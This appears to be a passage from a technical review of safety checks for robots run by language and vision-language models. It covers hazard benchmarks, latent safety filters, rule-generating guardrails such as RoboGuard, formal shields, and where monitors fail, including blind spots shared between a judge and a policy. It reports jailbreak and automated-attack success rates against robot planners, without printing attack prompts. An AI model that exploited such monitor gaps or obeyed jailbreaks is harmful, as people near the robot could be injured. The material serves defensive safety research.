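All these methods need recordings or reference images of the specific hazard. A vision-language model (VLM) might recognise the danger of a pan within a child's reach without them, because its training data includes a lot of text about accidents. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the goal as meeting the "innumerable" commonsense constraints of places where people live and work.

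Google DeepMind tests this ability with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the reports into 319 written scenarios, and the video generator Veo produced 287 short clips in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The benchmark also includes 164 images that test whether a model respects the limits of a given robot body, for example by not choosing an object too heavy for it. People supplied the correct answers.

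The best models did well on text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. Results were weaker where a runtime check would need them most:

- The top scores were 74% for judging how an action would change the risk and 66% for judging how severe an injury would be afterwards.
- Accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text for GPT-5, and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1.
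- Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the clips.
- Every model broke the limits of the robot's body in at least 38.6% of the image tests, and the worst did so in 75%.

Half a second matters, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm in that time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason in writing about the robot's limits before answering, and these models respected those limits better than all the general-purpose models did.

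These scores describe models from 2025, and Google has since released stronger ones. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced Gemini Robotics ER 2 that July and called it the company's safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. She also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the model now processes live video instead of still images so that it can catch failures such as spills as they happen.

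### What people can inspect and certify

Even when a network makes the safety judgement, a person has decided what counts as a failure. In the test with red blocks, Nakamura and colleagues labelled a block as fallen if it was within 1 radian, or about 57 degrees, of the table. Agrawal and colleagues based their definition of "similar" on the positions of objects in the image. These definitions are as fixed as any written rule, and an auditor can read them, but the auditor can't read how the network extends them to a scene that nobody labelled.

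ETL is easier to inspect, because anyone can look at the reference images, the threshold, the temporal rule and the distance in each frame. But Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues concede that the predicates are not fully interpretable. An engineer can see that the distance rose to 0.427, but not whether the gripper or a shadow caused the rise. A VLM can generate a written explanation of its verdict, which Jindal and colleagues count as a gain in transparency, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

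Certifying a learned safety judgement is harder still. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong. Even a perfect solution of the value equation would guarantee only that the robot does its best within its own representation of the world. Google DeepMind's VLMs can stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

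Conformal calibration can certify a safety filter's error rate without anyone having to understand the network. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calibrate the filter on unsafe actions so that the probability of it accepting a new unsafe action is at most, say, 2%. This works even with a badly trained network, but the filter will then reject more safe actions. The backup action that replaces a rejected one must also be safe. The calibration examples in their experiment came from random actions, so the guarantee doesn't yet extend to the actions a planner would choose.

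### When the judge and the policy share blind spots

An average error rate can also understate how often a learned judge will miss a particular policy's unsafe actions. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action 5% of the time and the judge misses 10% of unsafe actions on average. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of all proposed actions are unsafe and get past the judge. If the judge fails in the same situations as the policy, the figure could approach 5%.

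Mootz and colleagues built a small test of this problem. A planner steers a simulated ball through a maze that contains one block at a random position. The block appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The team compared three filters, all calibrated to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The first uses the planner's own latent state. The second uses the same kind of world model as the planner, but with safety labels added to its training. The third has a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels. The team also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was unsafe in one and safe in the other.

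| Source of the filter's latent state | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the hazard | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% |

The planner's encoder received images of the block but did not preserve the block in its latent state. No filter that relies on that latent state can detect the block, however good its classifier is. The calibration still held on average, because most hazards were walls. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals with the filter that had a separate encoder, as many as with no filter, but only 39% with the filter that shared its latent state. However, the filter with the separate encoder let through more contacts with walls (6% of runs, compared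 with 1%).

The experiment used one simulated maze and one world model, but the mechanism is general. It fits the classification by Wan and colleagues, who group latent safety filters with verifiers whose signals describe the model itself and relate only indirectly to the task. A separate encoder is a partial remedy. In the experiment it learned from the same recordings as the planner, and it would probably have missed the block too if those recordings hadn't contained blocks.

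VLM judges can share blind spots with a policy in other ways. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) has a VLM draw a path on the camera image, chooses whichever of the policy's proposed movements follows it best, and retrains the policy on the successful runs. This raised success in simulation by an average of 10%. But if the VLM draws a path that carries a full cup over the laptop, the policy will learn that path, and the same VLM is unlikely to flag it later. At Google, the policy and the model that checks its commands both belong to the Gemini Robotics family. The ASIMOV-2.0 test has a similar problem because Gemini helped write the scenarios on which Jindal and colleagues tested it. The hospital reports and human answers reduce this risk, but a hazard that Veo can't depict convincingly won't appear in the video test.

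Fixed rules may still share the policy's mistakes, because the recogniser they rely on may have learned from the same images. But engineers can check each fact the recogniser reports against a ruler or a different kind of sensor, whereas they can check a judgement like "this looks dangerous" only against human opinion.

A learned safety check is therefore easiest to justify as an addition to fixed limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes such an arrangement, with reasoning about danger on top of low-level systems that prevent collisions. A check that can only stop the robot earlier leaves those limits intact, but latent filters replace the robot's action with one of their own. In the language-conditioned stacking tests, the filter enforced the order of the blocks but not collision avoidance, and the arm increasingly ran into the stack once two or three blocks were in place. So the fixed limits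 have to apply to the filter's actions as well as the policy's.

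## The view that a model may write the rules if a fixed program enforces them

The hand-written rules for the table don't mention the cup. A learned judge might notice it, but such a judge would be hard to inspect. Some researchers therefore use a language model to turn a general rule into a specific one for the scene, and a fixed program to enforce that rule.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that robots need layered safety checks that take account of context, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. Few robot movements are harmful in every context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. As Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out, the tilt, flow and path can be the same in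 both cases. A limit on the arm's movement therefore can't distinguish between them. The rule has to mention the hand, which may appear long after engineers have set up the robot.

Another option is to train the policy itself to behave safely. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) objects that such training puts no barrier between the model's decisions and the robot's movements, so nothing outside the model can stop an unsafe action if the training fails in an unfamiliar scene.

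### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard for robots whose plans come from a language model. Before the robot starts, a designer supplies some general rules and a list of the commands the robot can carry out. The team used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, RoboGuard then does the following:

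1. It receives a map of the scene from the robot's mapping software. The map is a graph of objects and places, with links that show which places connect and from where the robot can reach each object.
2. A second language model, separate from the planner, receives the map, the general rules and the list of commands. It reasons through the rules one by one in writing and produces a temporal-logic formula for each.
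3. A fixed program joins the formulas with "and" and compiles them into a state machine.
4. The program runs the planner's proposed commands through the machine. If the machine ends in an allowed state, the robot carries out the plan.

The formulas may mention only the robot's own commands, applied to things on the map. Suppose a user tells the robot to run into a person standing in region 2. The second model might write "always not goto(region_2)". A plan of goto(region_1) followed by goto(region_2) breaks this rule, so the robot doesn't carry it out.

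The second model never receives the user's messages, so a user who persuades the planner to do something harmful still can't directly influence the rules. But both models were GPT-4o in the experiments, so they could both miss the same hazard.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last stage as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows. But their published algorithm either keeps the whole plan or discards it and returns only the safety formula, so if one step of a ten-step plan is unsafe, it discards all ten.

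### What the attack tests measured

The team tested RoboGuard against deliberate misuse, which they regard as the worst case. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and worded the request for each in ten ways. Using three kinds of simulated setting gave 210 trials for each type of attack.

| How the user made the harmful request | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
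|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Inside a standard text designed to get around refusals | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| In wording found by an automated attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The planner's own training led it to refuse almost every plain request, but failed against the other two kinds. When the attack program could also see the map and RoboGuard's internal state, the robot carried out 5.2% of the unsafe plans. RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

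A further experiment shows that the remaining failures come from the formulas the second model writes. In a simulated office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. That rose to 12.8% when the model had to write its formulas without reasoning first, and to 25.7% when the team also made its output more random. The enforcing program was the same each time, so the whole difference came from the quality of the formulas.

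These tests provide little evidence about ordinary accidents. All seven behaviours are serious harms that a person asked for, and the three general rules explicitly cover most of them. The 2.3% therefore does not estimate how often the model would overlook a cup of coffee near a laptop. The safe tasks only required the robot to find objects and inspect harmless areas, so they were also an easy test of whether RoboGuard blocks too much.

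RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. In one trial on the real robot, a user told the robot to collide with a person, but the map did not yet show any people, so RoboGuard wrote no rule against it and let the robot explore. Once the mapping software had added a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot away. This worked because the software detected the person in time. The team concedes that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures and that preventing them would require separate safeguards on perception.

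### Rules from a camera image

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system in which a vision-language model writes the rules directly from camera images. If the image shows a wet-floor sign, the model might mark AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe. A segmentation model finds the sign's pixels, and a fixed program widens the region around them and projects it onto a grid of the floor.

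Each grid cell has a count of safe and unsafe readings, and the program treats the cell as safe if the share of safe readings reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the robot could enter a cell with 17 safe readings and 3 unsafe ones (0.85) but not a cell with 15 and 5 (0.75).

Enforcement in CORE really does change the robot's behaviour as little as possible. If the controller proposes the command u_nom, the program looks for the command u that minimises

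‖u − u_nom‖²

among all commands that don't take the robot towards the edge of the safe region too fast. A robot heading for the wet floor would therefore slow down or turn instead of abandoning its task. The team reports that CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as earlier methods that don't reason about context. Its guarantee allows for some missed detections, but it requires the system to recognise a dangerous region before the robot enters it.

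### A faithful rule and a plausible one

The RoboGuard paper proves that the robot's final plan always satisfies the generated formula, whatever the planner proposes. It adds that safety depends on whether the formula matches what the designer meant. The two can differ even when the formula is valid and mentions the right objects.

Suppose the designer's general rule for the table is "do not damage electronics", and the map lists some plates, a cup of coffee, a laptop and a vase. To protect the laptop, the model has to work out that coffee could ruin it. It might then write

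always (cup known to be empty, or (cup upright and at least 20 cm from the laptop))

where the program measures the distance across the table and ignores height. The words "known to be" matter, because they make the program treat a cup as full when the recogniser can't see inside it. But the model might instead write

always not (cup on laptop)

A program can compile either formula and enforce it without error. The verdicts differ as follows:

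| What the robot does | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the full cup upright, 30 cm from the laptop | Pass | Pass |
| Carries the full cup upright over the laptop | Fail | Pass |
| Tips the full cup over the laptop | Fail | Pass |
| Puts a cup known to be empty on the closed laptop | Pass | Fail |

The second formula misses the spill because the cup is above the laptop but never on it. It also forbids resting the cup on the laptop, which is fairly harmless. The first formula is better, but if a cup 20 cm away tips over, its coffee could still reach the laptop.

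RoboGuard's own failures were similar. Ravichandran and colleagues report that the second model tended to miss rules that involved a complicated order of events or a subtle meaning, such as that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

### Asking an expert to approve the formula

The most direct remedy is for a person to check each formula before the robot uses it. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. A person writes a rule in English, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." GPT-4 translates it into temporal logic, and an expert confirms or corrects the formula. A state machine then checks each action the robot's language model proposes. If an action would break a rule, the state machine blocks it, and the language model receives an explanation and tries again.

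The team compared this with just putting the English rules in the model's instructions. They used a household simulator and two sets of rules, one about the order in which the robot may enter rooms and one about handling objects.

| Set-up | Safe runs, room rules | Safe runs, object rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 30% |
| English rules in the model's instructions | 56% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not checked | 84% | 94% |
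| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

Correct enforcement should always score 100% in these tests, because the simulator supplied the true state of every object and a run counted as unsafe only if it broke the formulas. The third row is more informative, since it shows that translation errors made 16% of runs unsafe in one test and 6% in the other. These errors also reduced the share of tasks the robot completed, from 98% in both tests with checked formulas to 76% and 88% with unchecked ones.

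The Safety Chip's advantage over English instructions grew with the number of rules. In tests on a Spot robot dog with up to ten rules per task, the Safety Chip kept every run safe. The model with English instructions was safe in 34% of runs overall and in none of the runs with more than five rules.

Yang and colleagues cite research in which even experts found it easier to check a formula than to write one, but their own experts had also written the English rules, so they already knew what each formula was supposed to mean. A cafe owner with no training in logic would find the check much harder. The team suggests that a dialogue system could one day help such users by asking them questions. Quartey also tries to make sure the robot encodes what the user meant, with a system that turns an instruction into explicit constraints a person can inspect.

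Whoever the reviewer is, approval takes time, and a rule that RoboGuard writes when someone walks into the room is needed before an expert could review it. The reviewer also sees only the formulas that the model produced. If the model wrote three sensible rules about the laptop and none about the cup, the reviewer would have to notice the omission unprompted.

### Keeping the model away from the rules

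Engineers can avoid translation errors in the safety rules by writing the formulas themselves and using language models only for other work. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, took this approach with a simulated four-legged robot, in work presented at KR 2026, a conference on knowledge representation. One language model plans, a second turns each instruction into a 17-bit code for the robot's gait, speed and posture, and a third explains any corrections. None of them has access to the formal safety rules, one of which is

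always (if the ground is slippery, speed level ≤ 3)

Before the robot moves, software treats the rules as a game against the environment and computes a state machine, called a shield, that has a safe response to every move the environment is permitted to make. During the run, the shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. This takes about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available for each step.

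The team ran 480 simulated scenarios, each 20 seconds long, for each way of controlling the robot:

| Source of the instructions | Violations without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Planning model | 560 | 0 |
| Planning model that receives the explanations | 356 | 0 |

The explanations helped the planner avoid some mistakes, but only the shield prevented all of them. The shield also slowed the robot, whose average speed level fell from 10.95 to 7.08 in a separate test with vague or silly commands. The simulation gave the shield exact readings of the ground and slope, which a real robot would have to estimate.

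In this design, a translation error can make the robot do something the user didn't ask for, but it can't make it break a rule. But the shield covers only the hazards the engineers wrote rules for, which is the problem RoboGuard was meant to solve.

### Code that runs and code that fits

A model can also write the check as ordinary code. In *Code-as-Monitor* by Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o breaks a task into steps and lists the conditions for each, such as "the pan should stay level". Another model marks the relevant parts of the scene as a few points, lines or surfaces. GPT-4o then writes a short program that, for instance, calculates the pan's angle from the horizontal and reports a failure if it exceeds 15 degrees. A tracker follows the marked points, so the program can run continuously without calling GPT-4o again.

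Having a model write the rules as code can work much better than repeatedly asking a model whether anything has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested both methods in a simulated task where a robot had to pour tea while they disturbed the teapot. With the generated code, the robot succeeded in 30–40% of runs, depending on the disturbance. With repeated questions to a vision-language model, it never succeeded, because the model could hardly detect changes in the teapot's tilt from a single image. However, they did only ten runs for each disturbance, and they measured how often the robot completed the task, not how often the generated code judged a situation correctly.

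Before each step, the system tests every branch of the new code on the current state of the scene. If the code produces an error, GPT-4o rewrites it. This ensures that the code runs, but to make sure it fits the task, the system relies only on prompting GPT-4o to follow the specification closely.

For example, suppose GPT-4o reused the 15-degree limit for the cup of coffee. If the cup is 8 cm across and the coffee is 1 cm below the rim, it will start to spill at a tilt of about 14 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 1/4. The code would run correctly but report no violation when the spill began. Detecting the spill directly would also be difficult, because the method reduces a scene to points, lines and surfaces and can miss flowing liquid, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

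Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, faced a similar problem with a different kind of generated code, but could test whether the code suited the task. Their system uses GPT-4 to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training. They note that a reward function may run and still be a poor one, so the system writes 16 candidates, trains a policy with each and ranks them by a separate measure of task success that people defined beforehand. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate and a summary of its training, and writes 16 more. After five independent runs of five rounds each, the best reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

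The ranking works because the measure of success doesn't depend on the generated code. A reward function that looked sensible but taught the robot the wrong thing would score badly. RoboGuard and Code-as-Monitor have no such measure for each new rule. Creating one for "do not damage electronics" would mean checking whether the laptop still works after each trial, which is possible in a good simulator but expensive on a real table.

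### Comparing translations and replaying accidents

Two checks that take less effort could catch some bad translations. One is to ask several models for a formula and have a program search for a run that one formula allows and another forbids, so nobody has to read the logic. For the two formulas about the cup, the program might find the run in which the robot carries the full cup over the laptop. A person could then decide whether that run should be allowed.

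How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Models trained on much the same text probably make many of the same mistakes, as a learned judge and a policy can. RoboGuard, the Safety Chip and Code-as-Monitor each rely on a single translation, so their results don't show how much this helps.

If the formulas disagree and nobody is available to decide, the program can enforce all of them. Joining rules with "and" can only reduce what the robot is allowed to do, so a bad translation can't cancel a hand-written limit, such as the rule that the laptop may move no more than 5 cm. But each extra rule may block something harmless, and two rules can conflict. If one formula forbids the robot to hold the cup near the laptop and another forbids it to put the cup down there, a robot already holding the cup near the laptop has no permitted action.

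The other check is to replay runs that are known to have ended badly. If a recording shows coffee landing on a laptop, any formula that accepts the run is wrong. This check would expose "always not (cup on laptop)". It also needs recordings of safe runs, because a formula that forbids all movement would reject every bad run and so appear correct. Replaying a run through a state machine takes so little computing time that a robot could test each new formula before using it. Code-as-Monitor, which now tests its code on one state, could do something similar by also testing it on a few states in which the task has already gone wrong.

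A replay can test a rule only against accidents that somebody has recorded or simulated. An engineer with a recording of coffee spilling on a laptop can test every new rule about cups and electronics, but could probably have written a good one by hand. The model helps most with hazards that nobody has thought of, and nobody will have recorded or simulated those.

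## Whether mistakes come mainly from recognition or from the rules

When a safety check passes a run in which the robot spills coffee on the laptop, the recogniser may have reported a full cup as empty, giving a good rule a false fact, or it may have reported everything correctly when no rule mentioned the cup. Better cameras, more viewpoints and wider error margins address recognition errors. If a rule is missing, a person or a model has to think of the hazard, or the system needs a learned judge that can work without a written rule.

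Designers have to guess whether recognition or the rules will cause more mistakes when they decide where to put their effort. In certified control and perception contracts, the rule is treated as given, and most of the work goes into establishing the facts. Latent safety filters and RoboGuard are built on the assumption that the rule is the hard part.

### Correct facts, imperfect rules

When a simulator supplies the true positions and contacts, any wrong verdict must come from the rules or the software that applies them. The human audit of *SAFEMANIP* found no mistakes in the 81 violations and 19 passes it covered. Huang and colleagues also compared human demonstrations with policy runs. On RoboCasa365, the verifier found a violation in 0.73% of judgements for the demonstrations and 6.6% for the policies, where a judgement is roughly one rule applied to one run. On LIBERO, the figures were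 0.10% and 0.8%. If the reported violations were mostly noise, the two groups' rates would not differ so clearly.

The small sample of passes matters more because violations are rare. On RoboCasa365 the reviewer confirmed 73 violations, which at a rate of 0.73% implies about 10,000 judgements. If the verifier had wrongly passed just 1% of those, it would have missed about 100 violations, more than it caught. A reviewer checking 19 passes would still have found no errors about 83% of the time. The viewing software also showed the reviewer the verdict and a timeline of every predicate beside the video, which helps explain the verdict but also makes it easy to agree with.

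The audit also covers only the 20 rules. If an operator had held a full cup over a laptop, no rule would have applied, so there would have been no judgement to review.

Other rules besides the grasp rule needed repair, even with perfect facts. Huang and colleagues report that most of their ten simplified rule templates would give wrong verdicts on some runs if applied literally. For example, the template for doors and drawers requires the robot to back off after hitting an obstacle and return the door to a safe state. A robot that sensibly gave up on the door would fail this template, so the final rule requires only that the robot start to back off within five seconds.

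The hygiene rule's verdicts rest on correct facts, but the rule requires something the robot cannot do, and rewording it can't fix that. Many of the kitchen tasks start with raw food already touching boards and plates, and the simulator has no action for washing. Once the gripper has touched raw food for more than a second, any lasting contact with something clean breaks the rule. A policy that does the task exactly as a person demonstrated it can therefore fail. Policies broke the rule 1.15 to 1.96 times per opportunity, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the benchmark rather than to the policies.

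A badly chosen threshold can do as much damage. The collision rule ignores contacts that last 20 frames (one second) or less. When the team doubled that limit, agreement with the human reviewer fell from 100% to 75%, presumably because the rule then ignored real collisions. Changing the six other thresholds they tested did not affect agreement.

### When a camera supplies the facts

Verdicts based on images are far less reliable. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to compare pictures from before and after a step and decide whether the robot had completed it. They made most of the failed examples by spoiling successful recordings, either by altering the robot's movements in a simulator or by pairing real images with the wrong instruction. In tests, the model recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones.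 Its success with failures depended on the type:

| What went wrong | Failures detected |
|---|---|
| The scene did not change | 96% |
| The gripper missed the object | 89% |
| The gripper did not close | 86% |
| The robot handled the wrong object | 85% |
| The right object ended up in the wrong place or state | 61% |

The last row matters most for safety rules, because conditions like "within 5 cm of its starting place" and "cup upright" depend on an object's place and state. In one error, the model recognised that the robot had moved a pot to the right-hand burner, but not that the pot was above the burner rather than below it.

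The model describes and analyses the images in writing before it answers, so Pacaud and colleagues could look for where each error began. An annotator read 300 of these texts, 100 from each of three real-world test sets. The description was already wrong in 75%, 68% and 93% of the errors in the three sets. In the other errors, the description was right but the analysis drew the wrong conclusion.

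This is the most direct evidence that recognition is the main problem, but it is weaker than it looks. Given the model's accuracy on these test sets, each percentage is probably based on fewer than 25 errors. The written description may not reflect what the network computed, since the annotator checked only that the final answer agreed with the analysis. The criterion was also simple, because it covered only whether the robot had done the step. A rule that had exceptions and depended on earlier events would give the analysis more chances to fail.

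Changing the model's input is a better test of where its mistakes come from than reading its explanations. Judging completed steps depended on fine visual detail, and using several camera views instead of one raised accuracy from 72% to 83%. Training the model to reason in writing raised it only from 80% to 83%. Written reasoning helped more (78% to 84%) when the model judged a plan before the robot moved. At that stage it had only one image, and much of the answer was in the text of the plan.

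Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *INSPECT*, tested a verifier that checks claims about the assembly of machines, such as that a gear is fully inserted. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or, when it lacks evidence, undecided. The team gave it 60 single frames, 20 for each correct label, and gave the same frames and claims to a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model.

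| | *INSPECT* verifier | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims identified | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supported claims accepted | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Other claims wrongly accepted | 1 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

Even when given the assembly procedure, Qwen3-VL accepted 12 of the 40 and identified none of the contradicted claims. Ignorance of the procedure therefore doesn't explain its errors, which suggests that they come from recognition. But the test included only 20 contradicted claims, so the specialised verifier's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. An annotator also chose the claim for each frame, whereas a working robot would have to decide what to check.

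The part detector's results suggest how hard this kind of recognition is. On 304 images with 905 labelled parts, a new training method raised the number of parts that the detector both located and named correctly from 88 to 190, which is still only 21% of the total.

Sometimes the camera view doesn't contain the information needed to check a claim. Two people graded robot views of 22 gearbox set-ups and could decide whether the claim was true from only 35% of the starting views, although every set-up had at least one view that was sufficient. Wen and colleagues' method for choosing a better camera position raised that share to 42%, but the verifier reached no additional correct verdicts after the camera moved.

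### Warnings without a threshold

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, November 2026) reports what at first looks like the worst result for recognition. The study tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 25 recordings of mobile robots moving around people and obstacles. Fixed rules labelled each of the 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, using measured distances and, for one robot, bumper contact. None of the 96 combinations of model, number of past frames and type of input recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 out of 1,419. The best overall accuracy was 73.4%, barely above the 71.6% that comes from labelling every frame safe.

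The models rarely gave early warnings at a useful time. Farooq and colleagues examined 24 of the combinations and counted each "potentially unsafe" label as a warning. To be useful, a warning had to leave the robot enough time to stop without coming so early that it meant little. Even when the team accepted warnings up to five seconds earlier than the robot needed, no combination gave a useful one for more than 19 of the 86 unsafe events. Most warnings came too early. The best two combinations gave a warning before 84 of the events, but a model that labelled every frame "potentially unsafe" would also have given one before nearly every event.

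These failures may have less to do with recognition than they seem to, because even a model that judged distance perfectly would have had to guess the limits. The team left the distance limits out of the prompt to avoid revealing how they had made the labels, and described an unsafe state in words such as "extreme proximity". The limits also differed between datasets, so a person 0.55 metres away makes a frame unsafe in one and only potentially unsafe in another.

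In half of the combinations, the model also received the distance to obstacles from a laser scanner, so it didn't have to estimate it from the image. It still recognised almost none of the unsafe frames. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views may make near-contact hard to classify, but that can't fully explain the errors of a model that has the distance in its prompt. The missing threshold is a likelier cause. For one of the robots, a one-line rule comparing the laser reading with 0.35 metres would have found the unsafe frames, because the team used that rule to label them.

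### A teapot in place of a vise

Rules can also miss a fault because nobody wrote a condition for it. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes software in which AI agents build simulated factory scenes for testing robots. Each scene must pass fixed checks, for example that no two objects overlap by more than 5 mm. A "critic", another call to a language model, then judges whether the scene suits the task. The team had two models build scenes for the same ten tasks, first with each model as its own critic and then with Claude Opus 5.5 as the critic for both.

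| Model that built the scenes | Critic | Tasks with a scene that passed every fixed check | Tasks with a scene that the critic also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same model | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Same model | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 3 |

One model appeared seven times as successful as the other when each had its own critic, but they were level when they shared one. Each row comes from a separate set of runs, so chance explains some of the difference, but critics also disagreed about the same finished scenes, for instance over whether a simple shape could stand in for a missing fixture and over gaps between objects and their supports.

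In the team's example, a teapot replaced a vise-like fixture. A teapot can pass every geometric check, because none of them tests whether an object can serve its purpose. The learned critics could miss the error too, because they were given catalogue descriptions but no image of the scene. Nobody knows how often the critics were right, since no person independently audited the scenes.

The same software also writes the criteria for scoring a robot's work, and Holiday Robotics warns that such criteria can run without error and still not match the task. As a partial safeguard, the software labels each condition in a task as measurable from simulator state, measurable only with a camera, or not measurable by either. The person who approves the criteria can then see which conditions are left out. Similar labels could list the known gaps in a robot safety check, but not the hazards that nobody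 has thought of.

### What the numbers can't settle

The studies variously count rules applied to runs, completed steps, single frames and whole scenes, so comparing the 100% agreement in *SAFEMANIP* with the 76% in *Guardian* doesn't show that recognition causes nearly all errors. About half of the examples in *Guardian*'s own test data were failures, while only 4% of the frames in Farooq and colleagues' study were unsafe. The image models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Models that size suit a robot with limited computing power, but their error rates are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

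A rough calculation suggests how much recognition could matter. If a recogniser with *Guardian*'s error rates had produced the roughly 10,000 verdicts on human demonstrations in RoboCasa365, and 73 of those cases were true violations, it would have caught about 55 of them and raised about 890 false alarms. Only one flag in 17 would have been genuine, whereas the reviewer confirmed every flag when the verdicts used true simulator state. *Guardian*'s 9% false-alarm rate comes from other tasks and shouldn't be taken literally here, but with violations this rare, even a much lower rate would produce far more false alarms than real detections.

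These studies are also biased in the other direction, because they all count departures from criteria chosen in advance. This works well for finding recognition errors and misapplied rules, but it misses hazards that have no rule. The evidence therefore suggests that, at least with small models, recognition is the larger source of mistakes for hazards the rules cover. It gives almost no indication of how many hazards the rules leave out.

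### An experiment that would separate the causes

One experiment could measure both kinds of mistake. A team would record several hundred real runs at the table and apply the same rules to each run twice. The first time, the facts would come from instruments, such as motion-capture markers on the laptop, vase, plates and cup, contact sensors on the gripper, and a scale to show how full the cup was. The second time, they would come from the recogniser and the robot's own cameras. Reviewers who knew neither the rules nor the verdicts would also watch each run and judge whether it was safe, because comparing the two sets of verdicts would reveal the recogniser's errors but not the gaps in the rules.

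| Reviewers' judgement | Verdict from measured facts | Verdict from recognised facts | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Pass | Pass | Rules missed a hazard |
| Safe | Fail | Fail | Rules were too strict |
| Unsafe | Fail | Pass | Recogniser caused a false accept |
| Safe | Pass | Fail | Recogniser caused a false reject |
| Unsafe | Pass | Fail | Both, but the errors cancelled out |
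| Safe | Fail | Pass | Both, but the errors cancelled out |

If the arm tips coffee over the laptop and no rule mentions the cup, the run belongs in the top row. If the arm pushes the vase 9 cm while a stack of plates hides it from the camera, the recogniser has caused a false accept. Runs in which a recognition error and a fault in the rules cancel out are easy to overlook, because the final verdict is right. A better recogniser would make those verdicts wrong, and the team might then blame it for the fault in the rules.

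The experiment would need a fair number of errors to show whether the recogniser or the rules cause more of them. If the check got one run in 20 wrong, 600 runs would yield about 30 errors. A split of 21 to 9 between recogniser and rules would be just enough to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level.

The choice of runs matters at least as much as their number. If the people who wrote the rules also staged the hazards, they would mostly stage ones that the rules already covered. Somebody else should choose the hazards, perhaps from accident records like the hospital reports behind ASIMOV-2.0. The team could use a dummy laptop, and water in place of coffee, as long as the recogniser still had to identify them from a camera image.

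Peng and colleagues' runs on a real robot arm already include human judgements of safety, but not the measured facts needed to apply the rules. The main expenses of the full experiment would be the instruments and the reviewers' time.

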